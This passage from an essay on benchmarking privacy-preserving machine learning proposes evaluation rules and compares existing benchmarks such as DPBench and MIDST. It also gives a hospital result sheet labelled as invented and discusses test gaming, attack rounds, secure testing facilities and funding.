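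4. Compare methods at equal utility, and include a well-trained ordinary model and whatever each organization could build alone. Methods can otherwise look private because they have learned very little, or look useful because nobody tried the simple alternative.
5. Give every method the same tuning budget, and add the privacy cost of tuning to its guarantee. Settings copied from an ordinary model make DP look worse than it is, while an unreported search makes it look more private.
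6. Report several fairness measures, with the number of people in each group and a margin of error. This stops authors from choosing the one measure that improved, and stops readers from treating a chance difference between small groups as bias.
7. Use several kinds of data, with at least two datasets of each kind, and list the results separately. Rankings have reversed even between retina scans and chest X-rays.
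8. Report computing time, memory, data traffic and the number of people whose full records the method needs, and publish working code. Accuracy alone makes encryption look free and hides the extra patients that DP may require.
9. Repeat the training with different random seeds and publish every result, including the failures. Many published gaps between methods are smaller than the variation between runs.

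Working code matters because a result that nobody can reproduce can't be compared fairly. In *SoK: Wildest Dreams*, Khan, Budzys and colleagues (2024) reviewed 26 works on encrypted training and reran some of the ones that had public code. They cite earlier research in which several papers on secure machine learning had no code, or had code that didn't reproduce their results.

The next table shows which rules the existing efforts satisfy.

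| Effort | Rules it meets | Rules it meets in part |
|---|---|---|
| DPBench | Tuning, repeated runs | Unit of protection, baselines |
| DPMLBench | Attacker and unit of protection | Attacks, baselines |
| LEAF | Several kinds of data | Computing cost |
| Collaborative Research Cycle | None | Attacker, attacks, fairness |
| Prize challenges | Computing cost | Attacker, attacks, baselines, kinds of data |
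| MIDST | Attacker and unit of protection | Attacks, repeated runs |
| PrivacyBench | Computing cost | Attacker, baselines, repeated runs |

None of the frameworks requires a full trade-off curve, a comparison at equal utility, or several fairness measures with group sizes. The last gap is the most surprising, because counting right and wrong predictions by group takes almost no extra computing once the test data includes group membership. Fairness has long been missing from the frameworks. *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Xu, Baracaldo and Joshi, 2021) proposed evaluating methods by phase, guarantee and utility, and left compatibility with fairness to future research.

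### A result sheet for the hospital

Nine requirements can produce hundreds of numbers, too many for a hospital manager to use. *Sharing is CAIRing* (Hyrup, Lautrup and colleagues, 2023) argues that regulators and ordinary people should be able to understand a privacy measure. It scores measures for synthetic data from 1 to 4 on comparability, applicability, interpretability and representativeness (whether the measure reflects the real level of privacy), then averages the scores with equal weight. By that rule, a measure with the lowest mark for representativeness and top marks for the other three would still get 3.25 out of 4. A common benchmark shouldn't let ease of understanding make up for a failure to reflect the real level of privacy.

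Here is how a sheet might look for a model that predicts a disease, trained with differential privacy. All the numbers are invented.

| Question | Answer (invented example) |
|---|---|
| What does the method do? | It adds random noise while the model learns, so that no single patient has much influence on it. |
| Whom does it protect? | The 20,000 patients whose records trained the model. It covers everything the hospital holds about each of them. |
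| Against whom? | Anyone who uses the finished model. It gives no protection against hospital staff, the cloud provider or a thief who steals the records, and none to new patients who ask for a prediction. |
| What is the guaranteed limit? | An attacker who wrongly accuses 1 in 1,000 outsiders can identify at most 18 in 1,000 patients. (For specialists: μ = 1, or an epsilon of 4.4 at a delta of 0.00001, including tuning. The full curve is attached.) |
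| What did real attacks achieve? | With the same rate of false accusations, they found 2 in 1,000 patients on average, and 9 in 1,000 of the test records we made as easy to find as possible. Without protection, they found 60 and 900. |
| How well does it work? | It catches 74 of every 100 patients who will get the disease and gives a false alarm to 12 of every 100 who won't. Without protection, the figures are 80 and 10. |
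| Is there a simpler way? | We stopped ordinary training early, at the point where the model also caught 74 in 100 with the same false alarms. Attackers then found 240 in 1,000 of the easiest test records. |
| Does it treat groups alike? | It catches 75 of every 100 future cases in the larger group and 65 in the smaller one. Without protection, it catches 80 and 77. False alarms are equally common in both groups. |
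| How sure is that? | The test included 900 future cases from the larger group but only 100 from the smaller one. The real gap could be anything from zero to about 20 in 100. |
| Does it work elsewhere? | At two other hospitals, protection cost 4 and 11 detected cases in every 100, compared with 6 here. |
| What does it cost? | Training takes six hours instead of one. An ordinary model needs only 8,000 patients' records to do equally well. |
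| How stable are the results? | We trained the model 20 times with different random seeds. It caught between 71 and 77 cases in every 100. |
| When does this expire? | We used the best attacks known in November 2026 and will test again within a year. |

Overall accuracy would have hidden the ten-point gap in detected cases. If 10% of the patients in each group will get the disease, accuracy is 86.7% for the larger group and 85.7% for the smaller one. The difference is only one point because most patients are healthy, and the model is equally accurate for healthy patients in both groups. A manager who read this sheet might reasonably decide to test more patients from the smaller group before buying.

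### Gaming a fixed test

If benchmark results decide which products sell, developers will be tempted to design for the test. The usual remedy is to test on hidden data, as MIDST and the prize challenges did. But a developer who submits hundreds of versions and keeps the best is partly fitting the hidden data, so organizers would have to limit submissions and replace the data regularly.

Canaries are easier to game than hidden patients. If developers know that the auditor plants mislabeled records, they can add a filter that drops records with unusual labels. The canaries would then look safe, while a real patient with an unusual but correct record might remain exposed. The near-perfect canary results for the filtered version of DP-SGD by Modi and colleagues show how large the effect could be. Auditors should design the canaries after a developer has submitted the method, and keep the design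 secret until the results are out.

NIST publishes measurements without a ranking, which removes much of the temptation. But buyers would make their own rankings from the published numbers, less carefully than a benchmark's organizers would.

### Keeping up with new attacks

A weak attack can make a model look more private than it is, so a benchmark needs regular attack rounds. NIST has tried this with federated models trained on genetic data. Teams attacked models of soybean genomes in March and April 2025 and models of cancer data in May and June, while a public leaderboard showed their progress. According to slides from a USENIX conference, most teams re-identified 20% to 30% of the records in the soybean phase, even when the models used DP. One team started from the idea that soybeans from the same region have similar genomes. NIST is also adding more computationally intensive privacy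 tests to its archive of protected tables.

New attacks may change generators' risk scores more than their ranking. Golob and colleagues found that the risk depended far more on how the synthetic table was made than on the attack. That is encouraging for anyone choosing a generator today. However, all fourteen of their attackers saw only the published table, and in MIDST, attackers who also had the generator did much better.

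Red teams find flaws that automatic tests miss. Anthony Cardillo, the runner-up in the US prize challenge, read the contestants' source code to look for mistakes in how they had implemented sound techniques. No attack score or proof would reliably reveal such mistakes. Hospitals could do some red-teaming themselves. *Putting Privacy to the Test* (Jansen, Ulmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes that research groups have one team anonymize a dataset while another tries to re-identify the people in it.

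### Testing on data that nobody may publish

Organizers can't put real patients' records online, so most have used substitutes. The pandemic track of the prize challenge used simulated populations of 7.7 million people in Virginia and 62 million in the UK, with records of who met whom and for how long. NIST chose soybean data so that a successful attack would harm nobody.

Simulated data is good for finding bugs and comparing running times. It is less reliable for measuring privacy, because the risk depends on how unusual real people are, and a simulation contains only the unusual cases its designers thought of. For example, a simulated population might have no patient with two rare diseases.

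The alternative is to send the methods to the data. A hospital or statistics office keeps the records in a secure facility, runs each submitted method and attack there, and releases only the results. The prize challenges already ran contestants' code remotely, though on simulated data. NIST lets official collaborators use its own hardware for testing. CAISI, NIST's center for AI standards, has also signed an agreement to use software from the nonprofit OpenMined that lets researchers analyze private data without seeing or copying it (ExecutiveGov, *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*). That agreement concerns evaluations of AI systems, but a privacy benchmark could work the same way.

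Secure testing has two weaknesses. Attackers who can't look at the data may miss leaks, so the facility would need a few vetted red-teamers who can see it. Publishing a list of the records an attack identified would also reveal who was in the training data, so the facility should publish only totals and withhold any total that covers only a few people.

### Who pays

Maintaining the benchmark would take more resources than its first release. If it tested ten methods on five datasets and trained 64 models for each combination, the number Aerni and colleagues used for their defenses, it would need 3,200 training runs. At six minutes each, the time for a small image classifier, the runs would take 13 days on one machine. At six hours each, as in the invented result sheet, they would take more than two years. Even if the organizers stored the models to test them against later attacks, every new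 method or dataset would need new training runs.

Prizes fund work only for a short time, and the US challenge, which awarded $675,000 in total, has closed. A permanent benchmark needs an institution to run it, and NIST is the obvious candidate in the United States. Its tasks under federal law, quoted in slides from NIST (2026), include supporting measurement methods and testbeds for privacy-enhancing technologies, but the law doesn't guarantee a budget for this work. Vendors could pay a fee for each test, as manufacturers in other industries do for safety certificates, provided that they can't choose the auditor or withdraw a bad result.
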